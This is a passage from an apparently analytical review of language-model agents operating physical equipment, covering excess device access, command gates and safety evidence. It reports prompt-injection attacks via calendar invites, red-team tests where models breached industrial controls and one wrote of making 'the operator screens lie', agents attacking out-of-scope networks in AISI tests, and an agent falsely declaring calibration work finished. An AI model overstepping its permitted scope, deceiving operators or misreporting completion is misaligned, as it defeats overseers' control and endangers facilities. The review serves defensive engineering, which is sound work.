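It is less clear whether the recoveries needed a language model. Most configurations failed in seven scenarios, all with a failing condenser or a leaking drum. Eleven other scenarios also stopped the plant when no agent intervened, and eight of those include a tripped pump with a spare beside it. A fixed rule that starts the spare might handle many of those eight, but Vyas and Mercangöz compare the agents only with no intervention.

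The failures closely match the STPA categories. When the drum leaked, the unchecked GPT-5 nano lowered the setpoint for the drum's level, which drew liquid out faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 without an agent. The command was within its permitted range and addressed the right equipment, but it moved the level in the wrong direction.

In another scenario, where the hydrogen vent was restricted, the same unchecked agent kept reducing the feed and changing the pressure setpoint. This kept the plant running past about 178 minutes, when it would otherwise have stopped. But the repeated changes upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the drum ran low at about 237 minutes, after the original fault had ended.

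Without the fixed rules, Llama 3.2 3B did nothing in the four scenarios with a single tripped pump, although a spare was available each time. With the rules, it started the spare within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the form the rules require may have guided the small model towards a usable command, so the rules may have worked partly as a prompt.

The benchmark can't measure whether a command arrives too late, because the simulated clock stops while the agent decides. This probably makes the slower configurations look better than they would on a running plant. When the pump that returns liquid to the column trips, the plant stops 6.9 minutes later. Mistral 7B with the simulation check averaged 405 seconds (about 6.8 minutes) per decision. Detecting that fault took two minutes in a separate test, so on a running plant the command would probably have arrived after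 the stop.

In the four condenser scenarios, no single permitted action that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated kept the plant within its limits. The right response may be to call for help or shut down in a controlled way. An agent that always looks for a way to continue would get these cases wrong even if it understood the plant well.

A plant stop in this study normally means that a safety function worked as intended, so the figures measure lost production, not accidents. Vyas and Mercangöz also give the results in dollars, but the counts are more informative because about 90% of the $399,000 loss without agents comes from an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop.

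### Other tests and newer models

Kaushik and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on a simulated wheat field for 241 days. Each day the agents could add nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium or water in one of four fixed amounts, or do nothing. The researchers compared the model with a controller trained for about a million simulated steps using reinforcement learning, which improves choices through repeated trial and reward.

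With the site and weather used for that training, the language-model agents harvested 4,152 kg per hectare, 69% of the trained controller's 5,976, and used about an eighth as much nitrogen. With different soil, location and weather, the agents harvested 6,519 kg per hectare and the trained controller harvested 110.

The second result supports the idea that a general model handles a changed plant better. But the trained controller's data covered only one site and one year's weather, so it had little chance to learn anything that would transfer. A controller trained across many sites would be a fairer comparison.

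STPA would also expose a gap in the design. One agent chooses the action and another reviews it, but the reviewer can only change the amount, so it can reduce a harmful command but not cancel it. This is tolerable on a farm because the doses are small (the largest single watering was 2 centimetres), but a dome has no equivalent of a small dose.

Most tests for power grids and buildings are further removed from physical equipment. Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, asked agents built on three locally run models and one from OpenAI to find pairs of equipment failures that would overload a simulated grid. This is an engineering study task, and the agents sent no commands to a live network. For buildings, *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of work on heating and cooling, finds a persistent lack of validation in real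 buildings. It also cites a multi-agent system whose recommendations varied from run to run, which makes its behaviour hard to approve in advance.

Some of the industrial evidence is even more limited. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) had agents adjust a simulated mixing process and evaluated the results only qualitatively.

None of the agents in these simulations used the strongest models on sale by autumn 2026. GPT-5 nano is a small model, and the three open models in *OperAItor* have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Stronger models may well make fewer errors, but *OperAItor* shows that better diagnosis doesn't guarantee a better command. GPT-5 mini named a true fault first in 18 of the 20 scenarios, compared with 15 for GPT-5 nano, yet both proposed the same wrong remedy for the draining drum.

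### Learned controllers on real equipment

Learned programs that aren't language models have controlled real plants since at least 2018. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes one that Google used in several data centres. An earlier version, from 2016, only made recommendations, which operators found laborious to carry out by hand.

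Every five minutes, the new system read thousands of sensors and predicted how possible settings would affect energy use. It discarded settings in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits the operators had written. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen settings against its own limits. Operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time.

Google confined the system to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings. By Google's own figures, efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better after nine months. Comparison with a historical baseline is weaker evidence than a side-by-side trial.

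Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, ran such trials in the two commercial buildings. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based one alternated daily for three months. After adjustment for weather and cooling demand, energy use under the learned controller was 9% lower at a university and 13% lower in a building with shops, flats and a clinic.

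It had 12 settings, each with a fixed range. Chiller temperatures, for instance, could run from 40 to 52°F, so no choice of setpoint, however poor, could call for freezing water. Because the choices were so limited, software could generate up to 100,000 permitted combinations every five minutes and examine each one. Ten neural networks then predicted the effects, and the controller kept a combination only if

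μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction for a constrained measurement such as water temperature, σ is the disagreement among the networks, u is the limit, and α was set to 1. If the networks disagreed, the prediction had to be further inside the limit. A language model that can write any command offers no comparable list to search.

Setting the limits still took a lot of work. Engineers and building managers wrote 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on the measurements, and the managers had never had to state their requirements so precisely. Sometimes the constraints contradicted each other and left no permitted action. When that happened, or when the controller broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount, it handed the plant back to Trane's rules. Trane staff had to flip a switch before the controller could resume.

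Narrow ranges limit the size of the error a single command can make, but a command within the range can still be in the wrong direction, as the leaking drum showed. The cooling trials were safe partly because buildings warm up slowly and a proven controller was ready to take over. An observatory can more easily provide a backup controller than that much time to react, because rain comes with little warning.

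The chemical industry provides the longest record. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, reports that its learned controller ran part of a distillation column for 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022. Operators had previously set the valves by hand because existing automatic methods couldn't cope with sudden changes in the weather. The company trained the controller in a simulator, checked it against past and live data, and had experienced operators assess its instructions before it controlled the valves. The plant's existing interlocks stayed in place.

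Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after it had run for almost a year. According to *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated account by Yokogawa and its customer, the controller still operates two valves there, keeps the column's liquid level within 5% of its target and has cut steam use by 40%.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the cooling trials by Luo and colleagues as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

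All of these systems had people nearby. During the 35 days in Japan, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Plant staff say they weren't worried, since they could always switch it off and return to normal control.

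## How an agent comes to control more than its task needs

The learned controller at the Japanese plant moves two valves, and the staff know which two. Listing what a language-model agent can move is harder, because the agent usually works through accounts, networks and programs that people set up for other purposes.

To find an agent's reach, meaning every device it can affect, an engineer starts at the agent and follows four kinds of link. A network link lets the agent send messages to a device. A credential link, such as a password or an account that is already logged in, makes the device accept them. A software link runs through another program that passes commands on. A physical link runs from one device to the next through power, cooling or shared space. If R is the set of devices at the end of any such path, and T is the set that the task needs, then

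excess = number of devices in R that are not in T.

### Nine devices for a task that needs three

An agent at a small observatory might be given the task of photographing a list of galaxies. The task needs the mount, the camera and the filter wheel. The agent logs in with an account that the staff created for visiting astronomers. That account also gives it access to the focuser, the dome and a remote power switch. The switch controls power to a weather sensor, the network router and a heater that keeps ice off the dome's rails.

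| Device | How the agent reaches it | Does the task need it? | In reach without the power switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount | Account | Yes | Yes |
| Camera | Account | Yes | Yes |
| Filter wheel | Account | Yes | Yes |
| Focuser | Account | No | Yes |
| Dome | Account | No | Yes |
| Power switch | Account | No | No |
| Weather sensor | Power switch | No | No |
| Router | Power switch | No | No |
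| Heater | Power switch | No | No |

The reach is 9 and the excess is 6. If the staff remove the power switch from the account, it loses four devices, leaving a reach of 5 and an excess of 2. Removing the focuser instead would take away only one, so it makes sense to look first at devices that lead to others. The count is crude, though, because it weights every device equally, and unneeded control of the dome alone can be worse than unneeded control of four other devices.

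The weather sensor is the most worrying entry in the table. The agent has no command for it and can't change its readings, but it can switch off the sensor's outlet. Suppose the agent decides that the heater is warming the air and blurring the images. If it tries to switch the heater off and picks the sensor's outlet by mistake, the controller that closes the dome in the rain stops receiving weather readings.

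The outcome depends on how that controller was programmed. If it treats a missing reading as bad weather, the dome closes and the observatory loses a night. If it keeps the last reading, which was dry, the dome stays open when the rain starts. In that case the agent has disabled a safeguard, even though the rain rule is still in place and the dome motor still works. The command log would show one instruction to a power outlet and none to the dome.

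Switching off the whole unit would be worse because the router would lose power too, and no alarm could reach the duty engineer. If the agent runs on a computer elsewhere, it also couldn't send the command to restore power.

### Where the extra links come from

Shared gateways, like the visitors' account, can give an agent control over more than its task needs. A gateway is a computer that relays data and commands between other machines. It usually keeps its connections open so that it doesn't have to log in for every reading, and whoever controls the gateway can use those connections. In laboratory tests that the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published in October 2026, a model found a single supervisory gateway with live, logged-in sessions to 14 devices. These included every programmable controller the model had identified, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared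 every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. The devices belonged to two separate parts of the mock factory, but the gateway was already connected to both.

Some devices carry out any command that arrives in the right format, so an agent needs only a network connection to control them. Modbus, the protocol that carries commands at the Ganyu solar telescope, has no password check in its basic form. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes a group that has targeted controllers at American water, energy and government sites since at least March 2026. US agencies believe the group is linked to Iran. It uses the manufacturers' own configuration software, and the exposed controllers accept the connection.

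The same article argues that damage remains rare because few attackers know which command would cause it. One who did know broke into an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system, fixed the valves open and flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide. The need for expertise gives less protection against mistakes than against attacks, because leaving a dome open in the rain takes no expertise.

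Broad credentials are probably the easiest way to give an agent too much control by accident. The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an existing account, which often belongs to someone whose job is much wider than the agent's task. Default passwords have a similar effect. According to Help Net Security, the models in the Booz Allen tests relied mostly on these passwords and on the devices' own protocols.

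General-purpose tools make it hard to list everything an agent can control. A "move mount" tool lets an agent move the mount, but a command line, which runs whatever program the agent types, lets it use any program and any saved password that its computer account can open. The list of tools then no longer describes what the agent can do, as with the chemistry agent Coscientist and its "PYTHON" command. If an agent with a command line also had StarWhisper's instruction to retry until a call succeeds, it might look for another program that opens the dome when the dome's tool refused a command.

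Physical links are easy to miss because they don't appear on a network diagram. One pump may cool both a camera and the computer beside it. At Xinglong, the StarWhisper telescope shares its dome with another telescope, so if the dome had a motor, an agent that closed it would also stop the other telescope's observations. Shared power also limits the option of cutting power in an emergency. *The Factory Is Still Running*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece about AI in manufacturing, warns that cutting power or disconnecting equipment can itself create a hazard.

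### Text that redirects an agent

The agent also reads text written by other people. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it looks up as one stream of text, and it can wrongly treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Security researchers call deliberately exploiting this weakness indirect prompt injection. At an observatory, the sentence could be in an error log, an astronomer's message or the telescope's calendar, and whoever wrote it would not need an account on any device.

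*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that instructions in calendar invitations could make a commercial product, Google's Gemini assistants, operate physical devices. The researchers tested the attacks on their own accounts. After the user asked about upcoming events and continued the conversation, the assistant opened an apartment's windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. Google had assigned calendars and home devices to separate components and blocked one component from directly starting another, but this did not prevent the attacks.

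The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. In its statement in the paper, Google lists more confirmation requests before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. It says it tested these fixes internally and deployed them to users before the researchers published. Google also calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

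Nassi and colleagues estimate that a combination of defences would lower the risk of the window attack from critical to medium, and of the boiler attack from high to low. They used their own scoring system and assessed defences they had proposed themselves, so the estimates don't measure how well Google's fixes work.

An unattended facility is in some ways an easier target than an apartment. The home attacks began only when a person asked the assistant about the calendar, whereas an observatory agent may check its messages every few minutes without being asked. Confirmation requests are also less reliable when nobody is on site to answer them. An operator could send them to a duty engineer's phone, but at night the engineer may approve a request without thinking or sleep through it.

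The researchers also suggest a button that reverses what the assistant has done. They rate opening a window as easy to reverse but still severe in its effect on safety, because a burglar could enter before anyone closes it.

### What models can do when people tell them to attack

The Booz Allen tests instead measured how well a model can find its own way to equipment. The firm built an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, to stand in for a factory. It contained hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek news report, the firm used two advanced models from leading providers and declined to name them. The firm gave the models the networks' boundaries and some general directions, but no source code or technical documents.

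The models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it within minutes.

A person had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect. The tests therefore show what a model can do when it is told to attack and has permission for each dangerous step, but not what it would do without either.

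Firewalls, separated networks and security software slowed the models or blocked some actions. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local-control setting prevented a remote motor start. But the models often found another method. One model also identified a protective relay, a device that trips circuit breakers during an electrical fault, as critical for safety and then planned a possible way to take control of it. Its task was to find such routes, so this is not evidence of bad intent, but it suggests that a model's ability to recognise a safeguard does not justify leaving the safeguard within its reach.

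The model that found the gateway also took over the control-room display, and wrote that it could send real commands while making "the operator screens lie". It inferred this ability and did not deceive a real operator in the test, as Eurasia Review points out. The group of human attackers that targeted American controllers did change the data on operators' displays, Help Net Security reports. False data would be especially serious at an unattended site, because the duty engineer may have only the display to look at.

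The results warrant caution. Booz Allen chose the objectives and built the environment, and nobody can repeat the tests exactly because the firm did not name the models. It also sells defences, and announced a product against autonomous AI attacks (Booz Allen, 2026) on 2 September, about five weeks before it published the tests. However, the models mainly contributed speed, and their methods were mostly ordinary ones that a skilled engineer could have used, which makes the results easier to believe.

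The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, sells no such product. Its "Cooling Tower" range is a simulated network for practising an attack on an industrial control system. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%.

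An earlier version of the same model had failed a month before, so a facility that relied on that failure would have been reassured for only about a month. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed too, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that both models got stuck in the office-network steps that come before the control system. AISI had warned that the earlier failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking operational technology.

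AISI's networks had no active defenders, and the models started with access to them. The result is therefore weak evidence about a well-defended plant. It may be more relevant to a small observatory whose network has grown over the years and whose traffic nobody monitors. No title in AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 mentions a later result on the range, although OpenAI and others have released stronger models since May.

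In two further projects, people instructed AI models to emulate or plan attacks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at a US national laboratory used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. The security company Frenos asked ten models for plans to attack water and power systems. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Frenos supplied the information, and the models sometimes assumed access they did not have. On a real network, such a plan would fail at the step that needed that access.

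### Spread that nobody asked for

An agent that extends its control while doing some other job is a separate concern, with thinner evidence. An intrusion in Mexico has features of both. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Claude and GPT-4.1 to break into government organisations and steal data. At the water utility that serves Monterrey, Claude identified an industrial gateway as a valuable target. The attacker then told it to attack the gateway, and it tried to guess passwords but failed. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the security firm Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the operational systems. A person ordered the attack, but Claude had helped to widen the attack's aim from data to water equipment.

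Clearer evidence of unprompted action comes from an AISI cyber test that began in July 2026, with seven models and 122 runs. The agents were told to attack a set of simulated networks. OpenAI says the instructions identified the permitted networks and named several systems as out of bounds. Some agents went outside the permitted networks anyway, in 19 events, and AISI describes the targets as real people and organisations. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

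Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also entered outside companies' computer systems in 2026. In the trade magazine POWER, Leo Simonovich, who leads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, argues that these intrusions were side effects of pursuing another goal and that infrastructure operators should treat them as near-misses.

That is a sensible way to plan, but the comparison with an observatory is loose. The agents in AISI's test were already told to break into computers, and they broke into the wrong ones. An agent told to photograph galaxies starts much further from that behaviour. These cases are also only indirect evidence about machinery, because the targets were people and computer systems.

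An observatory agent may control more than its task needs without spreading to other systems. The agent in the example could control six devices it didn't need on the day the staff installed it, and it turned off the weather sensor while trying to take sharper pictures. No attacker was involved, and the agent broke no rule. For most facilities, such excess access seems a more likely problem than an agent hacking into the dome controls, and it is much easier to fix.

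### Removing the links

Two old security practices remove most of the links that give an agent more control than its task needs. Network segmentation removes network links by dividing a network into zones and letting only listed traffic pass between them. Least privilege removes credential and software links by giving each account only the permissions its task requires.

Industrial engineers usually plan their zones with the Purdue model, which arranges a facility in layers. Machinery and sensors are at the bottom, followed by controllers, supervisory systems and site-wide operations, with the office network at the top. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* describes the model as still widely accepted. An agent may cross these layers by reading email in the top one and sending commands near the bottom.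 Text can then travel through the agent from the office to the machinery, even if a firewall blocks direct traffic between them.

At the imaginary observatory, the staff could put the mount, camera and filter wheel in one zone and everything else in another, then give the agent an account that exposes only those three devices. The agent's reach would be 3 and its excess 0. POWER's Simonovich expects these measures to limit how far the damage from a breach spreads. The Booz Allen tests support a weaker version of this claim, since the barriers delayed the models more often than they stopped them. The same barriers should work considerably better against ordinary mistakes, because most agents have no orders to get past them.

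Least privilege can, however, keep the agent from fixing a fault. If the camera freezes at midnight and the agent can't use the power switch, the observatory may lose the rest of the night. Granting access to the whole switch would again give the agent control of the sensor, router and heater. A better solution is a small separate program that holds the switch's password and offers the agent one action, "restart camera", which turns the camera's outlet off and on. The agent can then recover the camera but can't choose another outlet. Here it makes sense to measure the agent's control in outlets instead of switches, because it can affect only one outlet.

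A similar compromise is possible for the dome. At a site like STELLA, where the roof can close with the telescopes in any position, the staff could let the agent close the roof but not open it. At worst, a mistake by the agent would then waste observing time.

Such restrictions help only if the agent can't remove them. Eurasia Review argues that the limits should be part of systems that an agent can neither persuade nor reconfigure, and that operators need a way to withdraw its access without shutting a process down dangerously. An instruction not to use the other outlets doesn't meet the first requirement, and neither does a restricted account on a computer where the agent can read the administrator's password.

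Neither practice removes a physical link. If the weather sensor and the camera share an outlet, the "restart camera" program will restart both, and the dome's controller will have no weather readings for about a minute. The staff have to move a plug or give the sensor its own supply, as the builders at Mount Hopkins did when they gave the roof a bank of batteries. They also have to keep the list of outlets up to date, because a technician who plugs a new rain sensor into the camera's power strip gives the agent control of that sensor's power without changing any permissions.

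## Checking each command before it reaches the hardware

An agent whose account can control only the mount, the camera and the filter wheel can still point the mount somewhere it shouldn't. A command gate is a program between the agent and the equipment that passes on only commands that meet set conditions. JW-ASTClaw's constraint checks are a simple command gate. Physicists at Duke University and the University of Maryland built a stricter one for their experiments, then attacked it to see what it would let through.

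### From a script to a single-use token

The Duke experiment holds a calcium ion and a charged molecule containing calcium in an electric trap, where lasers cool and measure them. The control system, ARTIQ, times the laser pulses to the nanosecond. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) connected an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 to ARTIQ through MCP. The agent writes its own control scripts instead of choosing from a list of routines, so nobody can review all its possible commands in advance. The physicists designed the safety gate for an agent that reasons badly or reads a misleading error message, not for one trying to cause damage.

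The agent can communicate only with the gate. When it submits a script, a syntax check reads the code without running it and rejects anything on a list of forbidden constructs, such as an instruction to start another program on the host computer. A simulator on a separate computer then runs the script with software models in place of the real devices. It lists every operation the script would perform, including each frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse. The gate compares these with the limits the laboratory has set for each device and blocks the script if any value is outside them.

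If every value passes, the gate issues a single-use token that permits a tool call with exactly these contents. If the agent changes even one number in the script after the check, the token does not cover the new version, which has to go through the whole check again.

The gate also stores each script it has approved, so that it can skip the simulation when the agent submits an identical copy. These approvals don't expire, and the gate doesn't detect changes to the limits, so staff who tighten a limit have to cancel the old approvals by hand. Wang and colleagues accept this because simulating every stored script again after each change would take too long. It might be faster to store the version of the limits with each approval, so that the gate repeats the simulation only when the agent resubmits a script approved under older limits.

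If a script uses a device for which nobody has set limits, the gate blocks it and refers it to a person, who can write limits for the device or issue a token for that one call. The gate also blocks the script and refers it to a person when it can't reach the simulator. The paper is inconsistent about unknown devices, though, because in its account of the tests, channels the staff haven't declared are out of scope and pass. Anyone who installs a similar gate should test it with an undeclared device.

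Not every platform blocks unknown devices. *Lightfall* (2026), which controls the experimental stations of an X-ray source, gives an agent access to a new device as soon as somebody installs the device's plug-in, and relies on the device's own controller and hardware safety systems to prevent damage.

### Hardware that the agent can't use

Some actions at Duke need a token from a person whatever the simulation's result. One is switching off the radio-frequency field that holds the ions, because the trap then loses them and the staff have to reload it. Commands to instruments outside ARTIQ, such as a waveform generator that drives a magnetic coil, also need one because the simulator doesn't model those instruments. A token from a person can allow several uses, and the staff can revoke it at any time.

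The laboratory keeps the agent from operating its most hazardous equipment in two ways. The simulator includes the valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber and the valve's high-voltage line, but the gate is configured to reject any script that operates either one. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap runs from a separate power supply over its own cable. The agent has no interface to the oven, which does not appear in the simulator's list.

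The second method is stronger because there is no rule to get wrong, but it is easier to undo by accident. If someone later connects the oven's power supply to a computer that the agent can use, the gate will not show the change. With a denied valve, the gate at least rejects the script, so staff can see that the agent tried to open the valve.

### What the attack tests found

The team ran the attack tests on a separate system at Maryland, with live control hardware but no trapped ions. They submitted 1,932 scripts, some written by a language model and some by hand, and predicted the outcome of each. About 250 other tests targeted the gate's internal interfaces, including token handling.

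The gate rejected every script that openly commanded a value beyond a limit, including scripts that built up the value gradually in a loop or placed it inside a recorded sequence of pulses. Nobody managed to use a token twice, use it for a different tool, or transfer an approval to an altered script. Some unwanted scripts passed because the syntax check and the simulator are both incomplete and one route around the review remains open.

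*Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary by QLab, the Maryland laboratory, reports that the gate correctly blocked every unsafe or disallowed request. This is true only if "unsafe" excludes the scripts that passed through those gaps and others that Wang and colleagues consider the laboratory's responsibility. The paper is much clearer about this.

The 1,932 scripts included 631 legitimate calibrations, and the gate approved all of them. If the agent's later scripts resemble these, the true rate of false rejections is probably below 0.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of false rejections to the gate's design, which uses fixed limits and no language model to make decisions. Fixed rules make verdicts repeatable but don't guarantee that they are correct. The gate is also designed to reject some legitimate work, as the next example shows, and the 631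 scripts included no work of that kind.

The team plans to replace the list of forbidden code with a list of permitted code. The gate would then err more often by refusing unfamiliar scripts than by admitting dangerous ones, which is preferable when the equipment is expensive. The team also plans a long unattended run. Until then, nobody knows how often the gate would have to stop an agent during ordinary work.

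### Scripts that depend on a measurement

Suppose a script counts the photons coming from the ion, then applies a weak pulse if it counts none and a strong pulse if it counts any. The simulated counter always returns zero, so the simulator lists only the weak pulse, and the gate never checks the strong pulse against its limit.

Simulating both branches would solve this case, but a script with n yes-or-no measurements has up to 2ⁿ paths, so twenty measurements can give more than a million. If a script repeats a step until a measurement succeeds, the number of paths has no fixed limit. Wang and colleagues therefore vouch only for scripts whose operations don't depend on measurements, and the syntax check rejects the others when it detects them. This restriction affected the team little, because its calibrations fix every pulse before the first reading.

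The restriction would be much harder to accept at an observatory, where scripts constantly act on readings. For example, if a star isn't in the frame, a script moves the mount and checks again. The alternative is to check each command when the script sends it. Osprey's *Add a Connector* describes this method. Osprey is software from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for connecting agents to control systems. It blocks all writes (commands that change a setting) until the staff enable them, and can then compare each one with a file of limits. It can also refuse writes to any channel that isn't in the file.

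A gate like this doesn't have to predict which branch a script will take, because it receives the value that the script actually chose. But it may refuse the fifth command in a sequence after the first four have already moved something. Staff can choose whether a refused write raises an error or Osprey skips it with a warning. Skipping could be dangerous at an observatory with a low roof. If the sequence is "park the telescope, close the roof" and the gate skips the first command, the roof closes onto the telescope.

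### Safe commands that achieve nothing

Neither kind of gate can check whether an experiment makes sense. At Duke, the agent built five calibrations, four of which needed no advice. For the other, a method for cooling the ions' motion, the operator told it to take more data, use a stricter test of fit and find a faster sequence. The faster version took 19 milliseconds instead of about 80.

The agent needed more help using a coil to cancel magnetic interference from the 60-hertz mains supply. It kept adjusting two settings, the overall strength of the cancelling field and a single time delay. The result improved and then stalled, because the coil and its amplifier shift each frequency in the interference by a different amount. The agent repeatedly declared the work finished, and operators had to redirect it before it corrected each frequency separately. The ion's quantum signal first collapsed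 after about 0.18 milliseconds without compensation, but lasted about 1.5 milliseconds with the final waveform.

The same model solved the individual problems when the team later gave them to it in fresh conversations. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had the knowledge but didn't recognise when its approach had run out of options, probably because its own earlier messages kept it trying the same approach. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one campaign with one model.

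All of this happened within the hardware limits, so the gate did not intervene. With nobody watching, the agent would probably have stopped at the mediocre result and reported success. That would not break anything, but it would waste time, and on a telescope it might mean weeks of poorly focused images.

### Limits that somebody has to write

A gate also depends on its list of limits, which can be incomplete even if it has a sensible value for every device. For example, two channels might feed light into the same laser beam, each capped at 80 milliwatts, while an optical component further along can tolerate 100 milliwatts in total. If the agent sets both channels to 60 milliwatts, each setting passes its own check, but the component receives 120 milliwatts.

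The three conditions, in milliwatts, are

p₁ ≤ 80, p₂ ≤ 80, p₁ + p₂ ≤ 100,

and a gate that checks devices one at a time knows only the first two. About 28% of the combinations that satisfy those two break the third. Lowering each cap to 50 would protect the component without a combined rule, but it would also forbid harmless settings such as 70 and 20.

Wang and colleagues make the laboratory responsible for writing combined limits, which is fair because no program can infer what an optical component tolerates. But their gate checks only the outputs that each script sets, on the grounds that any value left over was covered by an earlier review. That reasoning holds for a limit on one device but not for a limit on a sum. One script could leave the first channel at 60 milliwatts and the next could raise the second to 60, which would put the total over the beam's limit even though neither script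 exceeds it alone. To catch this, the gate has to count outputs that are already on.

Observatories have many limits of this kind. For example, two heaters may each be within their rating but together trip the breaker that also supplies the dome motor. The cooling trials at two commercial buildings needed 83 written constraints, and the staff of a small observatory would probably miss some of theirs when they first wrote them down.

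### Approving a whole plan

The Advanced Light Source, also at Lawrence Berkeley, is an accelerator that produces X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations. When the beam is interrupted, dozens of experiments stop, usually for at least half an hour. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent there that writes a complete plan before it uses any tool.

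In one demonstration, a user asked an agent to test an accelerator's insertion devices, which are magnets with an adjustable gap that the beam passes through. The agent had to look up the range of gaps used in the previous three days, then sweep each device from its widest gap to its narrowest and back while measuring the beam's size. It divided the work into stages, such as finding the right channels, retrieving old data, moving the magnets and drawing the graphs. Only moving the magnets changes anything on the machine, and the laboratory requires an operator to approve every stage that makes such changes.

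*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025), the paper on the software behind this agent, explains why the agent plans before acting. An agent that decides one step at a time can drift from its goal or miss a step that a later one depends on, and it gives people few natural points to intervene before something irreversible happens. With a full plan, an operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps, and can check, for example, whether "park the telescope" comes before "close the roof".

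However, the plan can't contain every number. In the demonstration, the agent calculated the widest and narrowest gaps from archived data while the plan was running, then wrote the script that moved the magnets. An operator who approved only the plan would have approved a sweep without knowing its end points. If the operator reads the code, approving the script is more useful, because the script includes the end points.

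Osprey's *Human Approval* says that each laboratory's staff can require human approval for all code that the agent writes, only for code that changes the control system, or for none. Osprey's *Control System Integration* explains that the software recognises code that changes the control system by searching for text patterns. Like Duke's syntax check, this search will miss a command in a form that nobody anticipated. Osprey's *Architecture Overview* describes a stricter sequence for single writes. A master switch must be on, the value and the size of the change must be within limits, and then a person must approve. This order is sensible because people never have to consider a command that the limits would refuse.

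Hellert and colleagues say that the preparation took minutes instead of hours and that the agent strictly followed the operators' safety constraints. The time saving is believable, although it comes from a single task. The evidence for the safety claim is that nothing went wrong during a supervised experiment. They report no attempt to make the agent break a limit, so the Duke and Maryland gate has much better evidence behind it, even with its gaps.

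### How much other laboratories allow

Fermilab, the particle-physics laboratory near Chicago, is more cautious. In the technical memo *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex*, Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues (2026) advise staff to treat everything a language model produces as a suggestion that needs human oversight and testing. They want the models to help people search logbooks and write code, not act as autonomous agents. Under this policy, a person sends every command, so there is little need for a command gate.

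Argonne National Laboratory lets agents operate some instruments at its X-ray source. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating such an agent as a fallible operator and never as a safety controller. Firmware or fixed code, which the model can't reinterpret, should therefore enforce limits on travel and speed and block forbidden combinations of settings. On the accelerator, Argonne uses Osprey mostly to read data. Where agents may send commands, Osprey checks each one against a list of permitted channels and their limits. For one measurement of the beam, the agent only chooses the configuration and starts a routine that people wrote and tested earlier.

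Du and colleagues also describe a tool server for Argonne's experimental stations that has no approval step of its own and carries out each write command as soon as it receives it. Its developers leave approval to the program that hosts the agent, because separate approval rules in every tool server would soon contradict each other. But someone who connects the server to a different host program may assume that the server handles approval. Du and colleagues warn that commands would then run without approval.

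*AI for Control Systems*, from the German research centre DESY, proposes a design in which fixed rules first check each recommendation from a language model. Where possible, the system then tries the action on a digital twin, a software copy of the facility that shows the action's effects on other equipment. A person sees the result and decides. Duke's simulator lists the commands a script would send, but a good twin might also show, for instance, that switching off an outlet would stop the weather sensor from reporting.

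Rehearsing commands on a digital twin is still mostly a plan. DESY's two prototypes write analysis code and data models for gamma-ray astronomy, and the trial on live telescope systems has not happened yet. Twins are also expensive. DESY interviewed people in thirteen sectors in early 2026 and heard that full simulations "do not scale economically" across many assets. A twin is also only as accurate as the records used to build it. If nobody has recorded which outlet the sensor uses, the rehearsal will show no problem, but the real command will still switch the sensor off.

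### Selecting a device before operating it

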